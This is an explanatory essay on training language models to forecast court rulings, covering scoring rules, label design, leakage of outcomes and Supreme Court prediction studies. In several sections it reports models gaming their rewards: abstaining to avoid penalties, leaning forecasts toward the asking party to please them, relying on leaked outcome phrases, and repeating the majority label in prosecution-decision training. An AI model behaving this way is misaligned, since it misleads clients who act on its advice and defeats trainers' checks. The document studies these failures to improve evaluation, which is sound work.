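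Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes forecasts highly overconfident. In a simulation with known probabilities, models trained this way gave the lowest available forecast to anything with a true chance below 50 percent and the highest to anything above it.

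The drivers' case shows why. When the model's forecasts cluster around 0.35, their Brier rewards vary more if the company wins than if it loses, in the ratio 0.65 to 0.35. Dividing by this variation shrinks the lesson from wins more than the lesson from losses. Ye and colleagues give a formula for the probability that training then aims at, which for large groups is about

(0.35/0.65) / (0.35/0.65 + 0.65/0.35) = 0.22

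Once the forecasts have fallen to 0.22, the same calculation gives 0.13, and the forecasts keep falling. An adviser trained this way would tell the company that its plan was almost certainly unlawful, and would tell a company with a 65 percent chance of a favorable ruling that it had nothing to worry about.

The remedy is to leave out the division. When Bereket and Leskovec did this for a model that predicted the results of gene experiments, its calibration error fell from 0.292 to 0.036. Its accuracy on yes-or-no predictions barely changed, from 67 to 68 percent, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues saw the same pattern in forecasts of world events. With the division, 39.3 percent of forecasts were within 10 points of 0 or 100 percent, compared with 7.9 percent without it. Dropping the division also made some answers drift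 into gibberish or switch languages, so the researchers added penalties for both.

### Choosing a scoring rule

Every proper scoring rule has the same ideal answer, but a model with limited training may not reach it, and the rules differ in which errors they penalize most. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news questions with five rules. The spherical rule behaves much like the Brier score. Of the two beta rules, Beta(2,8) penalizes errors most at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) at probabilities near 50 percent. All the models then forecast the same 965 new questions.

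| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 |

All five rules helped, but the first four are too close to rank from one training run each. When the researchers repeated the runs for the log and Brier rewards three times, their order flipped, with average Brier scores of 0.1651 for log and 0.1662 for Brier. The log reward remained better calibrated, at 0.0426 against 0.0655.

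For legal advice, the choice between these two rules matters less than keeping user approval out of the reward. The log reward is slightly better if the company will act on the predicted probability itself. Its forecasts also had less estimated random variation, so the company would be less likely to get a different answer by asking again. The Brier reward led to better use of relevant information, which would help a law firm rank its cases.

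Beta(8,8), which concentrates on probabilities around 50 percent, had the worst scores of the five rules on both measures. That is a warning for legal training, where such a rule seems a natural choice because many decisions depend on whether a claim is more likely than not to succeed. However, the researchers tuned none of the rules separately and tested none of them on law.

### What the ruling decided

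The scoring formula is useful only if the label measures what the model was asked to forecast. Suppose the court holds that the full-time drivers were employees but the weekend drivers were contractors. The trainers could record half a win for the company, and the Brier formula would still work, but p would then be the expected share of the dispute that the company wins. A forecast of 0.5 could mean an even chance of winning or losing the whole dispute, or certainty that the company will win half of it. Writing a separate question for each group of drivers avoids this ambiguity.

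Criminal cases often have several results. *JPO* (2026), a method for training models to predict criminal judgments, scores the overlap between the charges a model predicts and those the court accepts. It multiplies the share of predicted charges that were right by the share of the charges the court accepted that the model predicted. A model that predicts theft and fraud when the court convicts only of theft scores ½ × 1 = 0.5. This is a sensible way to grade a list, but the score doesn't depend on how sure the model was of each charge, so it can't train calibration.

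Legal issues can also depend on one another. Federal Tax Procedure (2019), a blog on tax practice, describes a tax benefit that requires the taxpayer to win two issues, with a 51 percent chance on the first and, if that succeeds, a 51 percent chance on the second. Each issue alone favors the taxpayer, but the chance of getting the benefit is only about 26 percent. Trainers should therefore ask the model to forecast the final result as well as each issue. If the court rejects the first argument and never reaches the second, the second forecast gets no label, because it applied only if the first argument succeeded.

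A court may dismiss the drivers' suit because they filed too late. Counting this as a win for the company would teach the model to treat a missed deadline as evidence that the contractor agreements are lawful. The trainers could discard the case, which makes p the company's chance of winning if the court reaches the main question. Or they could ask the model for three probabilities, say 0.21 that the court upholds the contractor status, 0.39 that it rejects it and 0.40 that it doesn't decide. The Brier score also works with more than two outcomes, and Ye and colleagues trained on that version. The company can still calculate its chance of winning if the court reaches the main question by dividing 0.21 by 0.60 (the sum of 0.21 and 0.39), which gives 35 percent.

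An appeal court may also send a case back to the lower court to decide again, which is called a remand. This settles whether the first decision stands. But if the appeal court only corrected the legal test, the drivers' status is still open, and the trainers should leave the label for it blank until the lower court applies the new test.

The model may also fail to give a usable forecast. If that earned the same as a forecast of 50 percent, a Brier score of 0.25, a model inclined to tell the company 80 percent could improve its score by not answering. Training would then teach it to withhold optimistic forecasts without making them more accurate. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues gave missing forecasts the worst possible score during training. Legal models asked for a yes or no answer can also gain by abstaining. One measure in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of how such models exploit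 rewards this way, gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model scores better on average by abstaining whenever its answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

Regulators produce many documents that look like rulings. A labor agency's order after a contested hearing is a good label for what that agency would decide. Opening an investigation only begins a dispute, and the agency may drop an investigation because it lacks staff or evidence. A settlement in which a company pays a penalty without admitting fault shows what the company was willing to pay to end the case.

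A private letter ruling is a written answer from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the U.S. tax agency, to a taxpayer who has described a transaction. The ruling can serve as the training label for the question "Will the IRS accept this treatment?", but a court may disagree with the IRS. The eCFR regulation *Substantial understatement of income tax* gives these letters less weight than revenue rulings, which the agency publishes for all taxpayers. A letter also stops protecting the taxpayer who received it if the request left out a material fact. Training should therefore give the model the same request the IRS received.

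These letters are also an uneven sample. The tax law firm Wood LLP notes that the IRS declines to rule on many issues, and that many taxpayers feel they can get a ruling mainly when they don't need one. Yahoo asked for a ruling on its Alibaba shares in 2015 and didn't get it.

No-action letters from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are narrower still. In them, the SEC's staff say they won't recommend enforcement if a company carries out the plan it described. Neither the commissioners nor the courts have to agree, so a letter can be used to check a model's prediction of the staff's response, but it can't establish that the plan is lawful.

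### Lawyers' words for probabilities

Lawyers usually describe a client's chances in words, and "a reasonable argument" may mean 20 percent to the lawyer and 60 percent to the client. American tax lawyers have partly solved this problem because penalties depend on how strong a taxpayer's position was. Their written opinions use a ranked set of standard phrases, to which practitioners attach rough probabilities. The table compares the scale from a panel of practitioners in the Federal Bar Association's *Tax Return Positions, Penalties, and Penalty Defenses* (2022) with the one in Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion*.

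| Phrase in the opinion | Federal Bar Association panel | Wood LLP |
|---|---|---|
| Will | at least 90% | 90% or better |
| Should | at least 70% | about 60% or higher |
| More likely than not | over 50% | over 50% |
| Substantial authority | at least 40% | about 40% |
| Realistic possibility of success | at least 33% | not listed |
| Reasonable basis | at least 20% | about 33% |

Only "more likely than not" has an official number. The regulation places "substantial authority" below it and above "reasonable basis" but gives no percentage. The Tax Adviser's *A substantial-authority scorecard and example for excluding Sec. 1202 gain* (2019) explains where the 40 percent figure for substantial authority came from. The government had intended substantial authority to be stricter than an older standard set at one in three, so practitioners settled on a figure between that and 50 percent.

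The standard also differs in kind from a forecast. It requires the legal authorities supporting a position to be substantial relative to those against it, and the regulation accepts that two opposing positions can both qualify. With a 40 percent threshold, both qualify whenever each side has between a 40 and a 60 percent chance of winning.

A tax position with a 35 percent chance of being upheld would have a reasonable basis on either scale but not substantial authority, so the taxpayer would generally have to disclose it on the return to avoid a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax. An approval bonus of only λ = 0.1 would raise the forecast to 40 percent and might persuade the taxpayer that disclosure was unnecessary.

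A developer could train the model to forecast a number and let ordinary software choose the phrase, so the model couldn't soften it. Rulings could then test the phrases directly. If the software uses "should" for chances of at least 70 percent, courts ought to uphold at least 70 percent of the positions it describes that way. Each probability on the scale is the chance that a position would be upheld if challenged. The regulation excludes the chance that the IRS will never audit the return, and the drivers' question must likewise exclude the chance that no driver will sue.

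### Asking the same question for each side

The side-swap test, which asks the model about the drivers once on behalf of the company and once on behalf of a driver, needs no ruling. When one side must win, the two sides' chances should add up to 100 percent, so if the model gives the company a 50 percent chance and the driver an 80 percent chance, at least one forecast is wrong.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used this logic on law students. In a class exercise, students were randomly assigned to argue one side of an insider-trading case or to act as the judge, and then predicted who would win in the U.S. Supreme Court. More than half of those assigned to the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the defendant. Because the assignment was random, the roles must have caused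 the gap. In most of the classes, the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect, which suggests that telling an AI or a human grader to be neutral may not be enough either.

The test can also measure the approval bonus. A model that adds λ/2 to the chance of whoever is asking will give the company a forecast of q + λ/2 and the driver a forecast of 1 − q + λ/2. These add up to 1 + λ, so the excess over 1 is the weight on pleasing the user. If the company's true chance is 35 percent, λ = 0.3 produces the forecasts of 50 and 80 percent.

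Asking from only one side can mislead in either direction. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 90 percent of the time with a user who said books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often with a user who preferred movies. The first result alone looked like flattery, but the two together showed a stable preference for books. Similarly, a model that gives the company a 90 percent chance may have good reasons for its confidence, and asking again on the driver's behalf would help show whether it does.

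But other inconsistencies can look like bias. Many models give probabilities for a statement and its opposite that don't add up to 1, even when nobody has a stake in the answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) took probabilities from the first word of Qwen3.8-27B's answers and measured an average discrepancy of 0.293. The sums tended to fall below 1 with this method and slightly above 1 when the model wrote its probabilities out. Trainers can avoid this problem by asking the same question each time, such as "How likely is the court to find that the drivers are contractors?", and changing only who is asking. They should also repeat each version several times, since a model's forecasts vary by chance. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) counts a discrepancy only when it is larger than random variation would explain.

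Trainers could include a penalty in the reward for any gap between the answers to the two versions, but a model that answered 50 percent to everything would avoid the penalty completely. So would a model that favored employers in every dispute, whoever was asking. The side-swap test detects favoritism towards the user within minutes, but trainers need rulings to check whether an answer is right when both versions agree on it.

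## How well court rulings can be predicted

A model trained on rulings can learn only what was predictable about them. Suppose judges decided contractor cases at random, favoring the company 35 percent of the time. After ten thousand rulings, a model would have learned only to give the company a 35 percent chance of winning, whatever the facts about vans or working hours. Real courts are more predictable than that, but it is hard to say how much more, because a forecaster can score well just by knowing which side usually wins or by picking up hints of the ruling in the text it reads.

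### Early contests over the Supreme Court

Most forecasting research concerns the U.S. Supreme Court, which now decides fifty to sixty argued cases each term. In a study published in 2004, Theodore Ruger and colleagues had a statistical model and 83 legal experts predict the outcomes of cases in the 2002 term, which began that October. The model used six facts about each case, including the area of law, the types of parties and whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. The experts, 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, predicted only cases in their own fields. The model got 75 percent of the cases right and the experts 59 percent, as Stiglitz recounts in *The Predictable Court* (2026). Counting the experts' predictions on each case as votes raised their score to 66 percent.

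Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) built a model that learned from earlier Supreme Court terms to predict later ones. It correctly predicted 70.2 percent of the Court's decisions and 71.9 percent of the justices' votes between 1816 and 2015, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. Justice Sotomayor worried that such forecasts might mean the justices weren't open enough to new ideas.

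### What always picking the petitioner achieves

A person who has read nothing about a case can do almost as well by always predicting that the petitioner will win. The petitioner is the party that lost in the lower court and asked the Supreme Court to step in. The justices choose which cases to hear, and they have more reason to take a case to correct a decision than to approve it. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) puts petitioners' historical success rate at 66 percent or more. Statisticians call the frequency of a result in a whole group of cases its base rate.

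In the 2024 term, the Court reversed the lower court in 41 of the 56 cases that Stiglitz studied. Stiglitz reran the two older models on that term and compared them with a new model. The table also includes FantasySCOTUS, an online league whose players predict the Court's decisions.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger's model, slightly adapted | 68% | 72% |
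| Katz's model, using only facts known by the hearing | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model without the hearing | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS players, combined | 81% | 76% |

Neither older model picked the winner more often than the rule that requires no reading. The players predicted more votes correctly than Stiglitz's model did, but fewer case outcomes. As Feldman points out, a forecaster can get most of the votes right and still miss the outcome by getting the deciding votes wrong.

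Stiglitz trained Llama-3.1-70B on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. Other language models first summarized the briefs, the lower court's decision, and the transcript of the oral argument, where the justices question the lawyers. The trained model used this summary to estimate each justice's chance of voting to reverse. A simulation then drew the nine votes 10,000 times, allowing for justices who tend to vote together, and counted how often the Court reversed.

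The model got 46 cases right, five more than always predicting reversal. A forecaster whose long-run accuracy was 73 percent would do that well by luck about one time in twelve. The model's Brier score was 0.16 for cases and 0.17 for votes. Stiglitz compares the score for votes with the 0.35 of a forecaster who is always certain of reversal, but that is an easy benchmark to beat. Giving every case a 73 percent chance of reversal would have scored about 0.20, so the model's error on cases was a little under a fifth lower than that of a forecaster who knew only the overall reversal rate.

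That constant forecast would also have been perfectly calibrated, since 73 percent of the cases ended in reversal. A model can therefore be well calibrated without taking into account the facts of any particular case. An adviser that gave every employer a 35 percent chance could be perfectly calibrated without helping the delivery company, which needs to know whether its contracts are better or worse than most.

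Stiglitz's model did worst on the less common outcome, in which the Court upheld the lower court. It identified only seven of those fifteen cases, and only one of the six that were unanimous. Stiglitz suggests that when the model had little information to use, it predicted the usual result. This is a sensible way to score well, and an outcome reward would encourage it.

### What the hearing adds

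To measure the value of oral argument, Stiglitz trained a second model without it. Accuracy fell from 74 to 70 percent of votes and from 82 to 71 percent of cases, slightly below the accuracy of always predicting reversal. The second model correctly predicted only three of the fifteen decisions that upheld the lower court. Including oral argument raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch and made little difference for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh.

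Much of the model's skill therefore came from how the judges reacted to the arguments. The delivery company wants an assessment before anyone has sued, when there are no reactions to read. Supreme Court cases are unusually hard because easy cases seldom get that far, so a model might need a hearing less to predict lower court rulings. But a high score on forecasts made after the hearing is weak evidence that a model can assess a plan in advance.

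Predictions based on the hearing can also be wrong. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police used a geofence warrant, which covers the phones that were near a particular place. After the hearing, as Feldman recounts, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow such warrants. The Court then ruled 6–3 that the government had carried out a search by acquiring Chatrie's location records.

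Three legal AI platforms had come closer. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes an experiment in which all three read the same case materials after the hearing and predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Chatrie. Two expected a 5–4 vote and one a 7–2 vote. However, a forecaster would predict reversal even without reading the materials, so a single success like this can't show whether the platforms understood the dispute.

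### Four language models and the 2025 term

Scores from different terms are hard to compare. FantasySCOTUS players predicted 94.74 percent of cases correctly in the 2025 term, up from 76.36 percent a year earlier, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Repeat Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2025* (2026). That 18-point rise is twice the difference in accuracy between Stiglitz's model and always predicting reversal. A forecaster who got 82 percent right would have beaten the players in the 2024 term but trailed them by about 13 points in the 2025 term.

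The rate at which the Supreme Court reverses lower courts can also change. Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* reports that the justices found fault with the federal appeals courts less often in the 2025 term. Lawyers thought the appeals judges were probably getting better at anticipating the Court's conservative majority. A model trained on earlier terms would then overestimate the chance of reversal, even if it had been perfectly calibrated on those terms.

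In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that conventional measures overstated their skill. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from relying on the Court's usual ideological alignment, with little analysis of the case. The models predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

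For example, a forecaster that predicts a 6–3 conservative victory in every case gets an inflated score when the Court rules unanimously for the conservative side. It gets the winner and six of the nine votes right, but it misses that the three liberal justices agreed, perhaps because the case depended on a missed deadline. A legal adviser who made this mistake would wrongly tell a client that the outcome depended on politics.

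Sarah Isgur, the editor of SCOTUSblog, saw the same tendency in an informal test described in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. Isgur gave a popular AI model the briefs from each case of the 2024 term. It predicted that 21 percent of the decisions would be unanimous and 42 percent would be 6–3. In fact, 42 percent were unanimous and 15 percent were 6–3. Isgur blames the models' training on media coverage that describes the Court in partisan terms. If she is right, training on rulings could correct the tendency, because a model that kept predicting splits would keep losing points. The models in both tests are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better.

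### Ordinary lawsuits

The delivery company's dispute would probably end in a lower court, where routine claims are common and settlement is an option. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) studied 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in federal and state courts across 12 states. At each filing, the paper's model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

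The model compared each filing with similar earlier ones, somewhat as a lawyer does. Software turned the text of each filing into a list of numbers, so that filings with similar facts and arguments had similar lists. It then found the earlier cases most similar to the new one and recorded how often plaintiffs had won them. These win rates were the five most useful inputs. Details about judges and law firms added comparatively little.

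Lera and colleagues trained the model on the 80 percent of cases that began earliest and tested it on the other 20,545. It predicted the outcome correctly at 61 percent of filings, compared with 45 percent for always answering "settlement". When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90 percent chance, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but it gave probabilities that high at only about one filing in twenty. When its probabilities were in the middle of the range, it was right about half the time. It identified only 40 percent of the filings from cases that the plaintiff went on to win.

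One might expect the forecasts to sharpen as evidence and motions accumulate. Lera and colleagues checked this using entropy, a measure of how widely a forecast spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability of outcome i. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, about 0.80 for chances of 70, 20 and 10 percent, and 1.10 when all three outcomes are equally likely. Among cases of the same length, average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout, so reading more of the record didn't help on average. Across all cases, average entropy rose from about 0.77 at the earliest filings to 0.88 at the latest because easy cases tend to end early. The late filings therefore come mostly from hard cases, which were already hard to predict at the first filing.

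More detailed information mostly improved forecasts that were already fairly clear. Lera and colleagues compared the full model with a basic one that used only facts such as the area of law, the types of parties and the stage of the case. In the group of filings with the lowest entropy, the two models' forecasts seldom differed, and when they did, the full model was right 90 percent of the time. In the group with the highest entropy, the forecasts differed for 45 percent of filings, and the basic model was right slightly more often. The law may have been unsettled in these cases, or the decisive facts may never have appeared in a public document. Either explanation fits the data, but only the second would allow an adviser to do better by asking the client more questions.

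Injury and other tort claims were the most predictable, while business, intellectual property and property disputes were the least. Cases with a company on either side were harder to predict than those between individuals. The delivery company's cases will probably be harder to predict for this reason, although many drivers' claims may be similar enough to earlier ones to be exceptions.

Some of the outcomes are not rulings on the merits. Lera and colleagues counted dismissals on procedural grounds as losses for the plaintiff, and they had to count a settlement as a loss too if the court's records showed only a dismissal. If the company paid its drivers to drop their suit and the court recorded only the dismissal, the label would show a win for the company. These forecasts help estimate how a suit will end, but trainers would need cleaner labels to teach a model whether the drivers were contractors.

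### How a ruling leaks into the question

Predicting a ruling from the filings in a pending suit is much harder than predicting it from the judgment, yet most research has used judgments because they are easy to obtain. Judgments leak the outcome even if nobody includes the result on purpose, because a judge usually writes the statement of facts after deciding who should win and chooses facts that support the decision. For example, a judge who has concluded that a company's drivers were employees will describe how its app set their hours and may leave out the driver who turned down shifts whenever it rained. The facts given to the model therefore make the case look one-sided.

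The wording also reveals the result. A judge writes that a claimant "failed to" prove something only after finding the proof inadequate. The word "failed" revealed the M&T Bank label in the same way.

The ruling itself may also be in a language model's pre-training text, in which case the model can recall the outcome without analyzing the dispute. Stiglitz cites an experiment in which Amit Haim and colleagues prompted existing language models to predict the 2023 term and got 76 to 82 percent of cases right. That appears to match Stiglitz's own result, but any training text that ran past the date of a ruling could have included reports of it. Stiglitz's model is based on Llama 3.1, which dates from July 2024, before the test term began. However, separate models condensed the documents, and one whose training text included a case's outcome could have put a hint of it in the summary.

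Even if a ruling is removed from the training text, a model can learn the result from news reports, law firm newsletters and later judgments that cite the case. It can also find this material by searching the web or a legal database during the forecast. For this reason, the lawyers who tested the three platforms on *Chatrie* published the predictions before the Court ruled.

Katz and colleagues' model used information about when the Court announced each decision, which nobody has at the hearing. The timing can leak information about the votes, because a divided court may take longer to decide. With the timing included, the model got 75 percent of the 2024 cases right instead of 73 percent.

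### Removing the hints in Employment Tribunal cases

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leaked hints of the outcome help models predict rulings. It used 33,158 claims from judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. Models predicted whether each claim succeeded, failed or ended some other way. Their input was a phrase describing the claim and a short summary of the facts, which a language model had written from the judgment with instructions to leave out the outcome. Human annotators still found hints of the result in 26 percent of the test claims.

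The best model whose workings the researchers could inspect used only three-word phrases. The language model DeepSeek flagged 200 of the 5,000 phrases because they seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". Watson and colleagues then removed these phrases at different stages. They scored the results by Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each of the three outcomes and penalizes both false predictions of an outcome and failures to predict it.

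| Forecaster | Macro-F1 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.27 |
| Original model, flagged phrases removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |
| Model trained on the 200 flagged phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Law PhD students given the same summaries | about 51 |

A model that used only the 200 suspicious phrases predicted outcomes better than doctoral students who specialize in employment law. This is weak evidence about anyone's legal ability, because the students had a summary of about eighty words or word fragments, while the model had learned from some 32,000 claims which phrases tend to accompany a win.

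The retrained model recovered more than half of the score the original lost when the phrases were removed from the test, and finished only 0.65 points below the original score. Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments remain usable if researchers check them for leakage. The result is encouraging, but the list of phrases was rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, DeepSeek's classification matched a law professor's only 53 percent of the time, and the professor and a PhD candidate agreed on 73 percent. The list probably included some harmless phrases, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a wage claim. It probably also missed some hints, so some of the retrained model's score may come from hints that remained in the text.

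Removing phrases also can't restore the facts that the judge left out. Watson and colleagues point to earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights, in which models performed worse when they learned from documents written before the judgment. Gaps in those documents may partly explain the drop, but a lawyer advising a client has to work with the same gaps.

The second row of the table is the closest to how a model trained with an outcome reward would be used. The model was trained on text containing hints and tested on text without them, which is what it would get if the delivery company described its own business. It scored 0.77 points lower than the model that had never learned to rely on the flagged phrases. The difference is small, but these were short summaries that had already been edited once to remove the outcome. A model rewarded for predictions from full judgments would have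 far more hints to learn from, and could earn high rewards by spotting them, which is useless to a client.

### What a clean test requires

A test of prediction should use documents that existed when the forecast was due. In an employment dispute, those are the worker's claim form and the employer's response, or the client's account if the aim is to test advice given before a suit. UK researchers can rarely get the tribunal's forms. American court filings are easier to get, and Lera and colleagues show how to use them. They excluded the filing that recorded the outcome and everything dated that day or later, and they compared each case only with cases resolved before that case began.

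A ruling must be newer than the training text of both the forecaster and any model that summarizes documents or searches for evidence. Shuffling old and new cases before dividing them into training and test sets is unsafe, because cases from the same term share political events and tensions among the judges. Stiglitz therefore held back a whole term for testing. A stricter version would also exclude training cases that ended after the forecast date, even if they began earlier, because their outcomes were not yet known. The safest method is to publish forecasts before the rulings, as Stiglitz has been doing with the 2025 term.

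Trainers should then compare the model with simple baselines on the same cases. One baseline should use the base rate from earlier years as its prediction, and for a court with well-known judges, another should use only how those judges usually vote. Trainers should compare the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted winners, and report results separately for the less common outcome, where Stiglitz's model did worst. They also need cases from several terms or a busier court, because with only 56 cases, a few lucky predictions can look like progress.

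Finally, testers can change a fact that should affect the ruling. If the model gives the delivery company a 35 percent chance of winning when the company sets the drivers' hours, it should give a higher chance when the drivers choose their own hours. If the forecast stays at 35 percent, the model has probably learned how often companies win but little about why they win.

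## What models learn when rewarded for matching rulings

A model can earn an outcome reward by working out how the law applies to the facts, or by giving the answer that is usually right. A rising reward therefore doesn't show which one the model has learned. The difference matters if the delivery company's contracts are unusual, because the usual answer may be wrong. Researchers have studied this mostly with small open models, on Chinese criminal cases or Korean civil cases. Outcome rewards improved predictions in some of these experiments and made them worse in others, and adding rewards for intermediate steps usually helped.

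### Matching the statute, the charge and the sentence

Chinese criminal judgments suit this kind of training because they state the statute articles the court applied, the charge and the sentence, and software can compare all three with a prediction. *JPO* does this in two stages. A large model first writes out the reasoning for about 240,000 cases in four steps (facts, statute, charge, sentence), and a smaller model learns to imitate it. Reinforcement learning on about 9,700 cases follows, with this reward:

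R = 0.75 × prediction + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

The prediction part of the reward compares the model's articles, charges and sentence with the court's and also checks the format. The predicted sentence scores e^(−3 × relative error), so predicting nine months when the court gave twelve scores 0.47. The structure part checks that all four steps are present and not trivially short. The consistency part rewards articles that usually go with similar facts, charges that go with those articles, and sentences that are common for the charge.

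Consistency in this sense means that the steps are typical of earlier cases. It is a reasonable proxy for good reasoning, and consistency scores had correlations of 0.64 to 0.72 with experts' ratings of the same reasoning. But it would also favor the usual sentence even when a defendant has an exceptional excuse.

The table shows results for a model with 3 billion weights. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones.

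| Training | Articles (F1) | Charges (F1) | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 |
| JPO without the consistency reward | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.481 |
| JPO without the structure reward | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.512 |
| Full JPO | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |

The charge score keeps most of its improvement when either reasoning reward is removed, while the sentence score depends more on the consistency reward. Because these ablations remove only one component at a time, they don't show what the outcome reward would achieve alone. Putting too much weight on reasoning also lowered both scores. When all three rewards counted equally, the charge score fell to 0.893 and the sentence score to 0.494.

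A reviewer with a legal background also rated the reasoning higher, without knowing which model had written it. The reviewer found the statute step satisfactory in 83 percent of cases after full JPO training of a larger model, compared with 63 percent after imitation alone. For the sentencing step, the figures were 71 and 49 percent. One reviewer's ratings are limited evidence, and they can't show which part of the reward was responsible for the improvement.

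*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the outcome reward. Its model, built on Qwen3-8B, searches statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines before it predicts. In one example, a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A search for "elements of the crime of fraud" misses what the owner intended when handing over the phone, which is what separates fraud from theft. If the model then predicts the wrong charge, an outcome reward lowers the score for the whole attempt without identifying the bad search.

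LegalEvolver adds a rubric score for each search query. A language model writes the rubrics by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same case and noting what the better queries contained. It revises the rubrics after each round of training, because once the model being trained has learned to include the key facts, it will start making subtler mistakes.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score (0 to 100) |
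|---|---|
| None, no searching | 43.7 |
| Imitation of its own successful attempts | 58.5 |
| The same, then an outcome reward | 59.9 |
| The same, then outcome and query rewards | 61.5 |

The outcome reward helped a little, and the query rubrics added slightly more. The model had already learned much from rulings by then, because the imitation stage used only attempts that got the articles, charge and prison term right. The rubrics also depend on rulings, because they reward searches that tend to lead to the court's answer. They therefore aren't an independent check on whether the reasoning is sound.

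On single-defendant cases, the outcome reward raised accuracy on statute articles by 0.8 points but lowered Macro-F1, which counts rare articles as heavily as common ones, by 1.1 points. The model may have learned a shortcut, choosing common articles more often, although differences this small could be due to chance.

### A right-or-wrong reward for prosecution decisions

Almost every defendant in these datasets was convicted, since Chinese courts acquit fewer than one in a thousand people whom prosecutors bring to trial. A model can do well on such data without ever asking whether the defendant is guilty. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, turned to an earlier decision, in which prosecutors choose whether to bring charges. (LJP is short for legal judgment prediction.) Prosecutors can go ahead, or they can drop the case in one of three ways:

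- insufficient evidence, when the evidence can't support a conviction
- statutory non-prosecution, when the conduct is not a crime or the law rules out liability
- discretionary non-prosecution, when the suspect committed a crime too minor to need punishment

Rulings can depend on fine distinctions. In one case, a village officer falsified records for 47,550 yuan in compensation. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the officer as a state functionary, for whom the crime of corruption starts at 30,000 yuan, and recommended prosecution. The prosecutors decided that the work wasn't a state function, so the 60,000 yuan threshold for company staff applied and the officer had committed no crime.

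Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 published decisions as a test set and trained Qwen3-8B on other cases. They made seven training sets of 2,000 cases each. One had 500 cases of each of the four outcomes. In the other six, one kind of non-prosecution made up 40 or 55 percent, and the other three outcomes split the rest equally. The model wrote eight answers for each case, and a variant of GRPO compared their rewards. The right decision received a reward of 1, a wrong decision in the correct format received 0.1, and an unusable answer received 0.

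Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given outcome that are correct. Recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the model identifies, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In each row below, the favored outcome made up 55 percent of the training cases.

| Favored outcome | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after | F1, before → after |
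|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 0.64 → 0.08 | 0.24 → 0.91 | 0.34 → 0.14 |
| Discretionary | 0.37 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.95 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| Statutory | 0.42 → 0.10 | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.33 → 0.16 |

After training on the set full of insufficient-evidence cases, the model found nearly all such cases in the test, but more than nine in ten of its "insufficient evidence" answers were wrong.

Lu and colleagues suggest that, for insufficient evidence and discretionary decisions, the untrained model gave the right label often enough for the reward to reinforce it. They also suggest that, because more than half the training cases had one label, the model could get a higher reward by repeating it without learning when it applied. The training rewards support this explanation. A model that ignored the facts and always gave the favored label would have received an average reward of 0.55 × 1 + 0.45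 × 0.1 = 0.595. The trained models did not do much better, reaching about 0.65 to 0.70.

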